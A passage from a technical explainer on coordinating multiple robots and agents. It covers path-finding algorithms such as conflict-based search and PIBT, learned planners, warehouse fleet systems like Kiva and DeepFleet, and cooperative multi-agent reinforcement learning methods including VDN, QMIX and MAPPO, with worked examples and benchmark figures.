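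Prioritized planning is fast because each robot needs only one search, but it can miss a solution. Suppose R1's goal were E2, right beside the door. If R1 goes first, it reserves E2 from step 3 on, and R2 can never leave the room. If R2 goes first, it reaches W3 at step 4 and R1 reaches E2 at step 6. Ten robots can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, so a planner can't try them all. If the planner in *Dynamic Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery in Robotic Cellular Warehousing Systems* (2026) finds no complete path for a robot, it sends the robot to a safe cell that conflicts with no reservation or task location.

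### Conflict-based search and priority inheritance

Conflict-based search doesn't need a priority order. It first finds each robot's shortest path, ignoring the other robots, and then looks for a conflict. In the example, the paths total eight steps and conflict in the door at step 2. As *A Conflict-Based Search Framework for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2021) explains, a constraint on either robot can remove the conflict. The search therefore splits into two branches, one that bars R1 from the door at step 2 and one that bars R2. In each branch, only the robot with the new constraint gets a new path.

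If R2 gives way, it enters the door a step later and swaps places with R1. A second constraint on R2 prevents the swap, but R2 then meets R1 in E2 at step 3. A third constraint produces the plan in the table, with a total of 11 steps. The search also has to consider branches that delay R1, and it always continues with the branch that has the lowest total.

Any plan without conflicts satisfies at least one of the two constraints, so splitting never discards a solution. The first conflict-free plan that the search selects therefore has the lowest possible total. However, the search can take a lot of computing time. Even this single encounter needed three constraints, and the number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of robots.

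Priority inheritance with backtracking (PIBT) gives up optimality for speed and plans only one step ahead. The robot with the highest priority claims the neighboring cell closest to its goal. If a lower-priority robot is in that cell, that robot inherits the higher priority and has to move away, pushing a third robot if necessary. If the second robot can't move, the first tries its next-best cell.

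A robot drops to the lowest priority when it reaches its goal. According to *Loosely Synchronized Rule-Based Planning for Multi-Agent Path Finding with Asynchronous Actions* (2024), every robot therefore has the highest priority at some point and reaches its goal. But robots may have to leave their goals to let others pass. *Time-Independent Planning for Multiple Moving Agents* (2020) also notes that robots are guaranteed to reach their goals only on a suitable map, such as a biconnected one, which stays connected if any single cell is closed.

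The two rooms don't meet this condition, because closing the door separates them. Suppose R1 has the higher priority and comes through the door, pushing R2 out of E2. If R2 moves to E1, R1 continues to E3 and R2 reaches W3 at step 7, as before. If R2 moves to E3 instead, it is in a dead end that is also R1's goal. R1 then waits in E2 for E3 to clear, and R2 can't get out past R1. E1 and E3 are equally far from R2's goal, so an arbitrary tie-break determines whether the agents succeed or deadlock.

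Another problem, identified in *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (2026), is that PIBT assumes a robot with a free cell to move to will leave its current cell at the next step. A robot that must first turn on the spot will still be there.

### Learning to choose each move

A robot can also choose its moves with a trained policy. In imitation learning, as *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) describes it, a central planner first solves many example problems. For each robot and step, the training data record the robot's local observation o and the move a that the planner chose. Training then minimizes the average of

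−log π(a | o)

where π(a | o) is the probability that the policy gives to the planner's move. After training, each robot runs the policy on its own observations, without the central planner.

*MAPF-GPT* (2024) took this approach with a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. According to *Advancing Learnable Multi-Agent Pathfinding Solvers with Active Fine-Tuning* (2025), MAPF-GPT was trained on a billion pairs of observations and moves from a search-based planner called LaCAM*. Each robot observes an area of 11 by 11 cells, including distances to its goal and the positions, goals and recent moves of nearby robots, and no central program resolves collisions.

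Reinforcement learning can replace or supplement the examples, but robots that choose independently may still hesitate at a door. *PRIMAL3* (He, Duhan and colleagues, 2026) explains that in open space it often matters little which of several good moves a robot picks. At a bottleneck, a policy that gives entering and yielding similar probabilities may alternate between them, so the robots keep blocking each other.

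He and colleagues gave their policy information about dead ends and about cells whose closure would split the map. During training, an expert planner intervened when the policy's output was uncertain. In operation, a version of PIBT converts the policy's proposed moves into collision-free ones. It also tracks how long each robot has waited, because priorities that reset at every step can leave the same robot stuck repeatedly. The system coordinated up to 100,000 simulated robots, and its success rates on random maps were comparable to those of leading search-based planners.

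Zheng and colleagues trained a network only to decide which robots go first. In each planning round, the network proposes several priority orders. A fixed planner works out the paths for each order, and the robots follow the best set for a few steps before the next round. In simulated warehouses, this raised throughput by 25% on average compared with random orders. The network tended to put robots in congested areas first. If even the best order leaves a robot without a path, a fixed repair step makes robots wait to avoid collisions. This step doesn't guarantee progress, because robots in a ring, each waiting for the next one's cell, may stay stuck.

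### How learned and search-based planners compare

*Towards Information-Optimized Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) compared conflict-based search with three learned planners, SCRIMP, EPH and DCC. With 10 robots, all four solved every problem. With 128, SCRIMP solved 70%, EPH solved 5%, and DCC and conflict-based search solved none. The failure of conflict-based search reflects its requirement for an optimal plan more than a general weakness of search, since planners that accept a slightly worse plan can handle far larger teams. *SIGMA* (2025) points out that a run succeeds only if every robot arrives, so a learned planner may have a low success rate even though most of its robots arrive.

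Throughput is more informative for a warehouse that never stops. *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields* (Choe, 2026) compares planners on six simulated maps with 10,000 robots each. In Choe's own centralized policy, a neural network processes the whole map once per step and scores the possible moves in each cell. The policy combines these scores with each robot's goal and adjusts the result where several robots are headed for the same cell. Fixed rules then cancel any moves that still conflict. Choe trained the policy on small maps with about a hundred robots, rewarding only the number of goals reached, and used it on the large maps without retraining.

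The table gives goals reached per step on three of the maps.

| Planner | How it works | Warehouse | Berlin streets | Random, 20% obstacles | Milliseconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choe's policy | Learned, centralized | 42.3 | 33.0 | 47.5 | 7–9 |
| SILLM-SG | Learned preferences, then PIBT | 42.3 | 21.6 | 32.5 | 13 |
| Follower | Learned moves along planned routes | 8.5 | 8.8 | 26.5 | 2,528–3,903 |
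| WPPL | Search that improves a PIBT plan | 42.8 | 19.9 | 34.3 | 1,187–1,809 |
| LLLG | Search with local guidance | 17.6 | 19.5 | 45.9 | 1,471–2,117 |
| PIBT | Fixed rules | 19.1 | 14.9 | 30.2 | 7 |

Choe's policy did best on three of the six maps and came within about 1% of the best planner on the others. Its main advantage over search was speed. In the warehouse, WPPL reached slightly more goals but took over 200 times as long per step. Follower, which is also learned, did worse than plain PIBT on all six maps, so training alone doesn't explain the result. In small teams of 8 to 64 robots, Choe's policy reached 95 to 99% of the throughput of RHCR, a search-based planner.

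The ranking also depends on the map. *Lifelong LaCAM with Local Guidance for Lifelong MAPF* (2026), which introduced LLLG, reported that the method had about 30% higher throughput than PIBT in a warehouse with up to 10,000 robots. On Choe's warehouse map, LLLG did 8% worse than PIBT, but 18 to 52% better on the other five maps.

### How deployed fleets divide the work

Real robots turn, accelerate and break down, so a deployed fleet also needs a layer that controls their motion. *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses* (Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz, 2008) describes the layers of the Kiva system, which Amazon later bought. A central program, the Job Manager, assigns robots, shelves and workstations to customer orders. Each robot has its own software agent, which plans its path with A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm, and controls its motion.

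People wrote the rules for all these layers. The Job Manager compares possible assignments using quick estimates instead of computing the best overall assignment, because orders change all day and travel times depend on traffic. Staff can also change the traffic rules directly. When an electrician had to drive a lift onto one warehouse floor, staff closed off the area and the robots took other routes.

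A broken robot doesn't stop the floor as a broken conveyor would, so Wurman and colleagues write that the system has no single point of failure. This holds for the robots, but the Job Manager is still a coordinator and needs a backup.

Amazon later added learned forecasts to its fleet software. In Amazon Science's *Predicting congestion in fleets of robots*, the path planner still chose each robot's route without considering the others. Researchers trained a network to predict the delay at each place on the floor over the next minute, so the planner could avoid busy areas. This raised throughput by 4.4% in simulation.

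Amazon Robotics' *DeepFleet* (2025) describes larger models, trained on movement data from hundreds of thousands of robots. A central coordinator issues the tasks, and the models predict how the robots will move. The most accurate model overall predicts each robot's movement from its surroundings, including the 30 nearest robots. In 60-second forecasts for seven warehouse floors not used in training, its error for the share of time lost to congestion was 3.4%. Its predicted paths were off by 8.7 meters on average, so it forecast overall congestion better than exact positions.

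According to Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination*, DeepFleet already helps assign tasks and route robots around congestion, which makes the fleet 10% more efficient. When it announced the model, Amazon also reported a 10% improvement in travel time. Amazon does not explain in either announcement how it measured the gain.

| Layer | Kiva's fixed rules, 2008 | What DeepFleet adds |
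|---|---|---|
| Task assignment | The central Job Manager compares estimated costs | Learned forecasts that help choose assignments |
| Traffic management | Each robot's agent plans a path with A*; staff can close areas | Learned forecasts that help robots avoid congestion |
| Motion control | Each robot's agent controls its movement | Nothing: the models predict movement but don't drive the robots |

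The motion layer handles local collision avoidance. In *Combining High Level Scheduling and Low Level Control* (2025), a scheduler assigns tasks, routes and times, and a separate planner for each robot adjusts its path and speed to avoid obstacles and other robots. The planner can react to a person in the aisle, for example, without waiting for a new schedule.

Symbotic, another warehouse company, also plans traffic centrally. Kuffner, its chief technology officer, writes in *The Bottleneck for Dense Storage Isn't Robot Performance. It's the Traffic* that the company's software replans about every five seconds, for more than 1,500 robots at large sites. Shipping deadlines determine which robots get priority, and the software treats those robots' paths as moving obstacles for the rest, as in the reservation table. Kuffner describes Zheng and colleagues' learned priorities, which Symbotic employees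 helped develop, as research in simulated warehouses.

Better task assignment can also prevent some congestion. *Robotic warehousing operations* (2024), a study with Amazon, added congestion limits to the assignment problem and raised throughput by 4 to 14% over earlier methods in computational experiments. Collecting several items from one shelf saves trips but can send robots into crowded areas, so the assignment has to balance saving trips against avoiding congestion. Amazon eventually wants DeepFleet to produce the assignments itself, which would make it a learned dispatcher.

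## Training agents together so that they can act apart

Agents can also learn to divide the work themselves, without a learned dispatcher, usually through reinforcement learning, which makes an agent more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. Because the goal is the highest total reward over time, an agent can learn to accept a small loss now, such as waiting at a door, for a larger gain later.

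### The cooperative problem

Researchers usually model a cooperative team as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it by these parts:

- a set of n agents and a set of states s, each a complete description of the environment
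- an observation oᵢ for each agent i, which usually reveals only part of the state
- an action aᵢ for each agent at every time step
- a probability P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) for each possible next state s′
- one reward r(s, a₁, …, aₙ), which the whole team shares
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count less

The team needs policies that maximize the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

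where rₜ is the reward at step t. With γ = 0.99, a parcel delivered 100 steps from now counts about 37% as much as one delivered immediately.

In a warehouse, the state would include the position of every robot and parcel, but R1 might observe only the nearest aisles. R1's policy can use only τ₁, the history of its own observations and actions. If R2 turned into the aisle to B a moment ago and is now out of view, R1 has to remember this to avoid duplicating the task.

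Finding the best policies is extremely hard in the worst case. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as NEXP-complete, which makes it provably harder than anything in NP. To act optimally, each agent would need to estimate both the state and what its teammates know and will do. Agents usually can't compute these estimates exactly, so many trained agents use a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next.

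### Why agents that learn alone struggle

The simplest approach is to let each agent learn by itself and treat its teammates as part of the environment. But that environment changes as the teammates learn. Suppose R1 and R2 each choose task A or B, and the team gets a reward of 1 only if they choose different tasks. While R2 chooses B 80% of the time, choosing A gives R1 an average reward of 0.8, so R1 learns to choose A. If R2's own training then leads it to choose B only 20% of the time, R1's average reward for choosing A falls to 0.2, and R1's experience is out of date even though the tasks haven't changed.

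Aina and Ha (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination*, call this a "moving target" problem. They reduced it by updating only one agent's policy at a time and adding agents gradually. Rashid and colleagues note that independent Q-learning, a common method of this kind, is not guaranteed to converge even with unlimited exploration, although it often performs surprisingly well in practice.

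A shared reward also doesn't show which agent earned it, a problem researchers call credit assignment. If R1 delivers a parcel while R3 drives in circles, both receive the same reward, and R3's training makes driving in circles more likely. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, call these spurious rewards. They arise because R3 can't observe the delivery that explains its reward. With more agents, a larger share of each agent's rewards comes from other agents' work.

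Rewarding each agent separately would make it clearer how much each one contributed, but it can work against the team. A robot that earns points only for its own deliveries has no reason to wait at a door so that another can pass. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that individual rewards often fail to encourage this kind of sacrifice.

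Training one central policy to control all the agents avoids the shifting environment, but the number of joint actions grows too fast as agents are added. Ten robots with five actions each have about 9.8 million joint actions. Even with two agents, Sunehag and colleagues found that central training could leave one of them "lazy". Once one agent had a useful policy, the other's exploration interfered with it and lowered the team's reward, so training discouraged the second agent from doing anything.

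### The smallest allocation game

The choice between A and B is the smallest allocation problem in which duplicate assignment can occur. Researchers call it the XOR game.

| | R2 chooses A | R2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| R1 chooses A | 0 | 1 |
| R1 chooses B | 1 | 0 |

A coordinator can send two robots to different tasks by giving each one an order. Trained agents can be unable to divide the tasks themselves, because engineers often train a single network and run a copy of it on every agent. This practice, known as parameter sharing, lets the network learn from the whole team's experience. But if both copies receive the same observation and always pick the action they rate highest, they choose the same task every time and receive no reward.

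Random choices help only partly. If each agent independently chooses A with probability p, they choose different tasks with probability

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

which is at most one half, at p = 1/2. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula to prove that a shared policy can't solve the game.

When n agents each choose one of n tasks, there are nⁿ combinations of choices, and n! of them cover every task. If the agents choose uniformly at random, they cover every task with probability n!/nⁿ, which falls quickly as n grows.

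| Agents and tasks | Chance of covering every task |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 4 | 9.4% |
| 5 | 3.8% |
| 8 | 0.24% |

In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) tested shared policies trained with several standard methods on this game. Two agents never succeeded when each took the policy's most probable action, but succeeded half the time when each sampled an action from the policy's probabilities. With three agents, sampling succeeded 22% of the time, as the formula predicts.

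Numbering the agents breaks the tie. If agent 1 always takes task A and agent 2 always takes task B, they succeed every time. Neither task suits either agent better, so this is a convention, like driving on the right. Fu and colleagues describe how agents can learn it, either with a separate network for each agent or with one shared network that takes the agent's number as an additional input.

Training can then find a convention without anyone choosing it. Let p be the probability that R1 chooses A and q the probability that R2 does. The chance of success is p + q − 2pq. Policy-gradient training changes each probability in the direction that raises the expected reward, and those directions are

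1 − 2q for p, and 1 − 2p for q

At p = q = 1/2, both expressions are zero, so neither probability changes. But if chance raises p to 0.6, the second expression becomes −0.2 and q starts to fall. Once q is below 1/2, p rises further, until R1 always chooses A and R2 always chooses B. If chance lowers p instead, the agents reach the opposite convention. With a shared policy, p and q must stay equal, so the agents can't separate in this way.

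Numbering the agents also helps in larger problems. Fu and colleagues trained teams for battles in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a test based on a strategy video game in which each agent controls one unit. When five marines fought six, a shared network won 35% of battles without agent numbers and 89% with them. Separate networks won 44%, and they generally did worse in large teams, perhaps because each network learns from only a fraction of the experience.

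Agents without numbers can break the tie if they exchange random numbers. Angluin proved in 1980 that identical processors can't do it deterministically. Patil and colleagues calculated how well random bits work. If each of n agents broadcasts k random bits, all the bit strings differ with probability

(1 − 1/2ᵏ)(1 − 2/2ᵏ) … (1 − (n − 1)/2ᵏ)

and the agents can then take tasks in the order of their strings. With five agents and ten bits, this works about 99% of the time, compared with 3.8% for independent random choice. Patil and colleagues proved that identical agents sending k bits each can't do better.

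They built the idea into a neural network. At every step, each agent broadcasts a random number and ignores teammates with lower numbers. The agent with the highest number therefore considers only the tasks, while the others also consider teammates with higher numbers. Two or three agents trained this way solved the game every time, but training failed with five. Agents must succeed by chance before they can learn from the reward, and five agents acting at random rarely succeed.

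In many real situations, the robots' observations already differ. If R1 is closer to A and R2 is closer to B, for example, a shared policy that sends each robot to its nearest task will work. Patil and colleagues' network did about as well without the ranking as with it in a food-gathering simulation where items kept reappearing at random places.

Agents with separate policies can still choose the same task if they learn by copying examples. Suppose R1 takes A in half of the examples and R2 takes A in the other half. If each robot learns only how often to choose each task, both choose at random and pick the same task half the time. *Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching* (2025) reports a similar failure in a version with continuous actions, where the correct pairs are (−1, +1) and (+1, −1). A model of the whole team learned both pairs, but the separate policies copied from it mostly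 chose actions near 0, which belong to neither pair.

*Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) solves this with a random signal that all agents receive, like a public coin toss. On heads, R1 takes A and R2 takes B, and on tails they do the reverse. The robots must still respond differently to the same toss, because identical agents would both take A on heads and both take B on tails.

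### Dividing the team's value among the agents

According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), centralized training, decentralized execution (CTDE) came from planning research, in which a central program computed policies for agents to carry out separately. Training usually takes place in a simulator, where the algorithm can use the full state, other agents' policies, or anything else that helps.

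Value decomposition, one family of CTDE methods, trains each agent to score its possible actions. The method learns a team value Q_tot, the total future reward to expect after a joint action, but builds it from separate values that each agent can compute alone. Sunehag and colleagues' value decomposition network (VDN) simply adds them:

Q_tot = Q₁(τ₁, a₁) + Q₂(τ₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(τₙ, aₙ)

Training adjusts all the agents' networks to reduce the difference between this sum and the team's reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. No agent needs its own reward. If deliveries depend on R1's actions and not on R3's driving in circles, the sum fits best when Q₁ accounts for the reward and Q₃ hardly varies.

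After training, each agent picks the action with its highest Qᵢ. Q_tot is the sum of the Qᵢ values, so these separate choices also maximize Q_tot, and the agents don't need to communicate.

Addition is a strong restriction, though. Rashid and colleagues' QMIX replaces it with a neural network that mixes the agents' values under one condition:

∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

QMIX requires that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's value. This is enough to ensure that the agents' separate best choices form the best joint choice. QMIX enforces the condition by allowing no negative weights in the mixing network. Another network sets those weights from the full state, so an agent's contribution can count more in some situations than in others. Engineers can discard the mixing network after training.

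Rashid and colleagues demonstrated the difference between VDN and QMIX with a small game for two agents. If both choose the first action they earn 0, if they choose different actions they earn 1, and if both choose the second they earn 8. No sum of separate values for each agent fits these payoffs, and VDN estimated the best outcome at about 6.5. When one agent could first choose between this game and one that always paid 7, VDN chose the game that paid 7. QMIX estimated the best outcome correctly and earned 8.

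But neither method can represent the two-task game. For VDN, the values of (A, B) and (B, A) must have the same sum as those of (A, A) and (B, B), because each pair of outcomes uses all four of the agents' separate values once, but the true sums are 2 and 0. VDN's closest fit to the four payoffs is 0.5 for each, which rates duplicating a task as highly as dividing the work.

If R1 values A at least as highly as B, QMIX's mixing network must rate (A, A) at least as highly as (B, A). If R1 values B more highly, the network must rate (B, B) at least as highly as (A, B). In both cases, the true payoff is 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. Fu and colleagues proved that the same limit applies to every method in which the best joint action always combines the agents' separate best actions, whether or not the agents share a network.

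Agents can still make the right choice when some estimated values are inaccurate. If the agents have different networks, QMIX could assign a value of 1 to (A, B) and 1/3 to each of the other three combinations. R1 would then take A and R2 would take B, although the value for (B, A) is wrong. In longer problems, errors like this can accumulate because training uses estimates of later values to calculate earlier ones.

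Fu and colleagues tested such a problem in a game called Bridge, which resembles the two robots at the door. Two agents start at opposite ends of a narrow bridge and must swap places, so one has to wait while the other crosses. Each step brings a larger penalty the farther they are from their goals, and the best possible reward is −0.48.

| Training method | Average reward over three runs |
|---|---|
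| Policy gradient, separate networks | −0.48 |
| Policy gradient, shared network with agent numbers | −0.48 |
| Policy gradient, shared network without numbers | −0.64 |
| QMIX | −1.18 |
| QPLEX, a more flexible value decomposition | −1.48 |

### Critics that exist only during training

Policy-gradient methods change the probabilities of actions directly, so they don't have to split the team's value among agents. They do need a measure of whether an action turned out better or worse than usual. In actor-critic training, a second network, the critic, helps train the policy (the actor) by estimating future reward. The critic isn't used after training, so it can use the full state and every agent's actions even though the policies can't.

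Foerster and colleagues' counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA) uses a central critic to assign credit. For each agent, it compares the value of what the team did with the average value if only that agent had chosen differently:

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ_b πᵢ(b | τᵢ) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, b))

Here a is the joint action, a₋ᵢ is the other agents' actions, and b runs over agent i's possible actions, each weighted by how likely the agent's policy was to choose it. Training makes the chosen action more likely if the advantage Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

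Suppose R1 takes A, R2 takes B, and R3 drives in circles nearby. The team earns 1. R1's policy had given A a probability of 0.6, and choosing B would have earned 0, so its average reward is 0.6 and its advantage is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. R2 had given B a probability of 0.3, so its advantage is 0.7. For R3, every action would have left the reward at 1, so its average is also 1 and its advantage is 0, which means the shared reward no longer reinforces driving in circles.

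An older method, difference rewards, compares the result with what would have happened if the agent had taken a default action. This usually requires an extra simulation for every agent, and someone has to choose the default. COMA's critic estimates the alternatives instead, so the credit it assigns is only as accurate as those estimates. Foerster and colleagues keep the critic small by having it score one agent's actions at a time, with the other agents' actions as input. For ten robots with five moves each, the critic needs five outputs instead of 9.8 million.

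Multi-agent proximal policy optimization (MAPPO) is simpler. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, adapted it from PPO, a widely used method for single agents. Its critic estimates V(s), the reward to expect from the current state, and the advantage A measures how much better or worse things turned out. Each policy then maximizes the average of

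min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

plus a small bonus for keeping its choices varied. The ratio ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps it between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If a good action had a probability of 0.5 and ε is 0.1, raising it above 0.55 in one update brings no further gain. Yu and colleagues suggest that these small changes also help with the shifting environment, since each agent's teammates change more slowly.

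MAPPO doesn't calculate what would have happened if one agent had acted differently. Foerster and colleagues had warned that without this calculation the learning signal is noisy, especially in large teams, because every agent's reward can change when one teammate tries a different action. Yu and colleagues nevertheless got strong results with MAPPO, though they found that it needed large batches of experience, which give more accurate estimates of how to change a policy.

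"The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games" compared MAPPO, a policy-gradient method, with QMIX, a value-based one, using the same amount of training experience. MAPPO did at least as well as QMIX on most StarCraft maps. With 27 marines against 30, it won 94% of battles, compared with 39% for QMIX. In a football exercise with three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper, MAPPO scored in 88% of attempts and QMIX in 8%. An earlier comparison by Rashid and colleagues had favored value-based methods, with VDN, QMIX and even independent Q-learning all well ahead of COMA, a policy-gradient method. Policy-gradient methods are evidently not always worse, and their performance depends heavily on the version and how carefully engineers tune it.

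A central critic can't solve the two-task game for identical agents, because they choose their tasks without it. That explains why MAPPO failed in Patil and colleagues' test. Like QMIX, MAPPO needs agents to have ID numbers or differ in some other way.

### Which methods remain standard

The main ideas date from before 2021, but researchers still rely on them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, calls centralized training for decentralized execution (CTDE) the dominant approach to cooperative multi-agent learning and gives VDN, QMIX, COMA and MAPPO as examples. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) also found it more common than either fully central control or fully independent learning.

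*Coordination Matters* tested VDN, QMIX, MAPPO and independent learners in its task-allocation environment. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) included MAPPO and a newer version of VDN among its reinforcement-learning baselines. COMA appears in neither of these recent comparisons, so it now seems more important for its way of assigning credit to individual agents than as a method to compare against.

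Both comparisons also included independent PPO (IPPO), a useful control because it differs from MAPPO mainly in that each critic uses only one agent's observations. In Yu and colleagues' StarCraft tests, the two performed similarly on most maps, though MAPPO won 94% of the battles with 27 marines and IPPO won 70%. Using theory and experiments, Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a central critic is not strictly better than decentralized ones.

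More information during training can help a lot, but whether it does depends on the task. In *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator, IPPO outperformed MAPPO in three scenarios, and the paper suggests that central critics may sometimes give misleading estimates. In *CoRe-MARL* (2026), where agents redistribute resources among service centers, MAPPO did much better, with an average reward of −5.68 over the last 100 training episodes, compared with −17.81 for IPPO. At the end of training, the worst-served center also received 31% better service with MAPPO.

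High scores on standard tests don't show that agents have learned to handle hidden information. Tessera and colleagues trained IPPO and MAPPO agents in 37 scenarios, with and without memory. Memory improved performance by a statistically reliable amount in only 16, which suggests that agents needed only their current observation in many of the others.

Simple Spread, a test that does require memory, closely resembles task allocation because agents must cover different landmarks without sending messages. Tessera and colleagues measured how much one agent's private history improved predictions of another agent's action when the second agent's own history was already known. Of the three tasks they examined in detail, the improvement was largest in Simple Spread. They interpret this as a sign that agents took account of each other's movements to avoid choosing the same landmark.

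### Learned messages

When observations alone aren't enough, agents can learn to communicate. In DIAL, an early method from 2016, one agent's network produces a message, and another agent's network uses it as an extra input. During training, the receiver's errors pass back through the message to the sender's network, which adjusts what it sends. Programmers don't define what the messages mean. R1 might learn to send a number near 1 when it is heading for A, because R2 then chooses better.

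Sun and colleagues note that such channels, unlike a central critic, remain in use after training. The agents therefore depend on the network, as robots in a consensus auction do. To save capacity, some methods also learn when to send a message or which agents may use the channel.

Agents can also choose in order, where each is told the choices made before its own. In the two-task game, R1 may choose either task, and R2 takes the other. Fu and colleagues showed that such a policy can learn all n! ways to divide n tasks, whereas separate policies settle on one. This procedure resembles prioritized planning and has similar drawbacks, since the last agent must wait for all the others and someone must set the order. Patil and colleagues observe that for identical agents, agreeing on an order is the same problem as dividing the tasks.

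Aina and Ha used indirect messages, modeled on the scent trails of ants. Their simulated robots carried pellets through a narrow tunnel and left marks on a virtual map as they moved. Each mark recorded whether a robot had recently been in that cell, whether it was carrying a pellet, and what it was doing. The occupancy signal ρ changed at each step according to

ρ(t + 1) = (1 − α)ρ(t) + β

where α sets how fast old marks fade and β is the amount that new activity adds. If α is 0.1 and nobody returns, a mark falls to about 35% of its strength in ten steps.

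Although each robot could read only the marks near it, up to eight learned to work together. MADDPG, an established central-critic method, failed with more than two. The robots also divided the work unequally, with some making many trips and others doing little, which kept the tunnel clearer than equal workloads would have. In a real warehouse, something would have to store the map and keep it available to every robot, so this method could bring back a single point of failure.

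### What still depends on a central decision

A CTDE team has no coordinator at run time, so no single machine has to stay up for the agents to keep choosing tasks. But people still make several important decisions for the whole team before it starts work.

Engineers have to build the training environment. If its aisles are wider than the real ones, the agents may learn to pass each other where there is no room. When a new kind of task arises, engineers can often add a column to a coordinator's table, but a trained team may need retraining, after which every agent must receive the new policy.

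They also have to choose the reward. In Aina and Ha's tunnel, after weighting, a robot received 0.5 points for moving closer to its goal, 10 for picking up a pellet, and 20 for delivering one. It lost 0.4 for colliding with another robot while empty, less than it earned for one step toward its goal. That may be acceptable in a simulation, but a warehouse with expensive robots or people on the floor would need a different balance.

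Finally, training often fixes the size and makeup of the team. The versions of MAPPO, QMIX and IPPO that Patil and colleagues tested could run only with the number of agents they had trained with. A convention can fail even when the number of tasks stays the same. For example, suppose agent 1 always takes task A and agent 2 always takes task B. If agent 2 breaks down, no one does B unless training included such failures.

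Patil and colleagues' own network accepts any number of agents. After training with four, it performed well at covering landmarks with teams of two to eight. In a StarCraft test, they trained it on battles with five units on each side, then ran it with eight without further training. It won 50% of the larger battles, while the version without random ranking won none. The flexibility came with weaker performance in the battles it had trained for, where it won 83%, compared with 100% for the standard methods.

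## How trained teams still conflict, and what breaks them

Training usually rewards a team for its overall results, so agents may keep duplicating each other's tasks if this barely worsens those results. Other failures appear only after training, when the agents work with partners that have different habits or when one of the agents breaks down.

### Conflicts that the score hides

In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab count conflicts directly, using their test environment STAT. The agents start from the same point, choose tasks scattered over a grid, travel to them and work on them for a fixed time. Every agent can observe the whole grid. An agent that has a task can't choose another until it finishes, and no other agent can choose that task in the meantime.

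An assignment conflict occurs when more than one agent chooses the same task at the same step. Forced idleness is the number of agents that lose such a conflict and have to wait a step. If three agents choose task A and two choose task B, there are two conflicts and three idle agents.

Cardei and colleagues trained teams in nine configurations, with 3 to 9 agents, 6 to 100 tasks, and grids from 5 × 3 to 50 × 30. They compared every pair of training methods within each configuration, making 276 comparisons. In 121 of these, the two methods' average returns (total rewards per run) were within 1% of each other. But in 31 of the 121, teams trained with one method had at least twice as many conflicts as teams trained with the other, and in 38, teams trained with one method had at least twice as much forced idleness.

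With five agents and 100 tasks, independent Q-learning scored 6,106 points and MAA2C, a method with a central critic, scored 6,090. But independent Q-learning averaged 0.101 conflicts per decision step, about six times MAA2C's 0.016.

The scoring probably explains much of this. An agent loses 1 point for an idle step but earns about 30 for finishing a task early in a run. When agents choose the same task, STAT also gives it to the nearest one before any of them travels. This fixed rule is a small allocation layer, and the trained agents already depend on it. Without it, two robots could cross the whole floor for the same box, and one would waste far more than a single step. Agents trained without the rule would also have more reason to avoid duplicates, so their conflict rates could be higher or lower than those in STAT.

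Cardei and colleagues also tested whether an explicit penalty would help. They retrained three methods with five agents and 12 tasks, subtracting 1 point for each agent that lost a conflict.

| Method | Who chooses the tasks | Reduction in conflict rate | Conflict rate with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDQN | One network for the whole team | 22.4% | 0.0756 |
| QMIX | Each agent, after joint training | 11.7% | 0.1241 |
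| Independent Q-learning | Each agent, after learning separately | 3.8% | 0.2334 |

Task return, which excludes the penalty, changed by less than 0.4% for all three methods. FDQN still produced duplicates even though a single network made all the choices. When a coordinator solves the assignment problem instead, the constraints rule out duplicates. A trained network learns to avoid them only as far as the reward penalizes them. A larger penalty might have worked better, but the experiment tested only one size.

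A team can have few conflicts because it does little work. Cardei and colleagues also trained four robots to carry shelves through the shared aisles of a simulated warehouse. With MAPPO, the robots failed to complete only 0.16% of the forward moves they attempted, compared with 2.27% with independent PPO (IPPO). But the MAPPO team averaged 0.12 deliveries per 500-step run, while the IPPO team averaged 2.7. The results varied widely between training runs, so they are weak evidence about which method is better, but they show why conflict counts need to be reported with the amount of work completed.

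### Partners with different conventions

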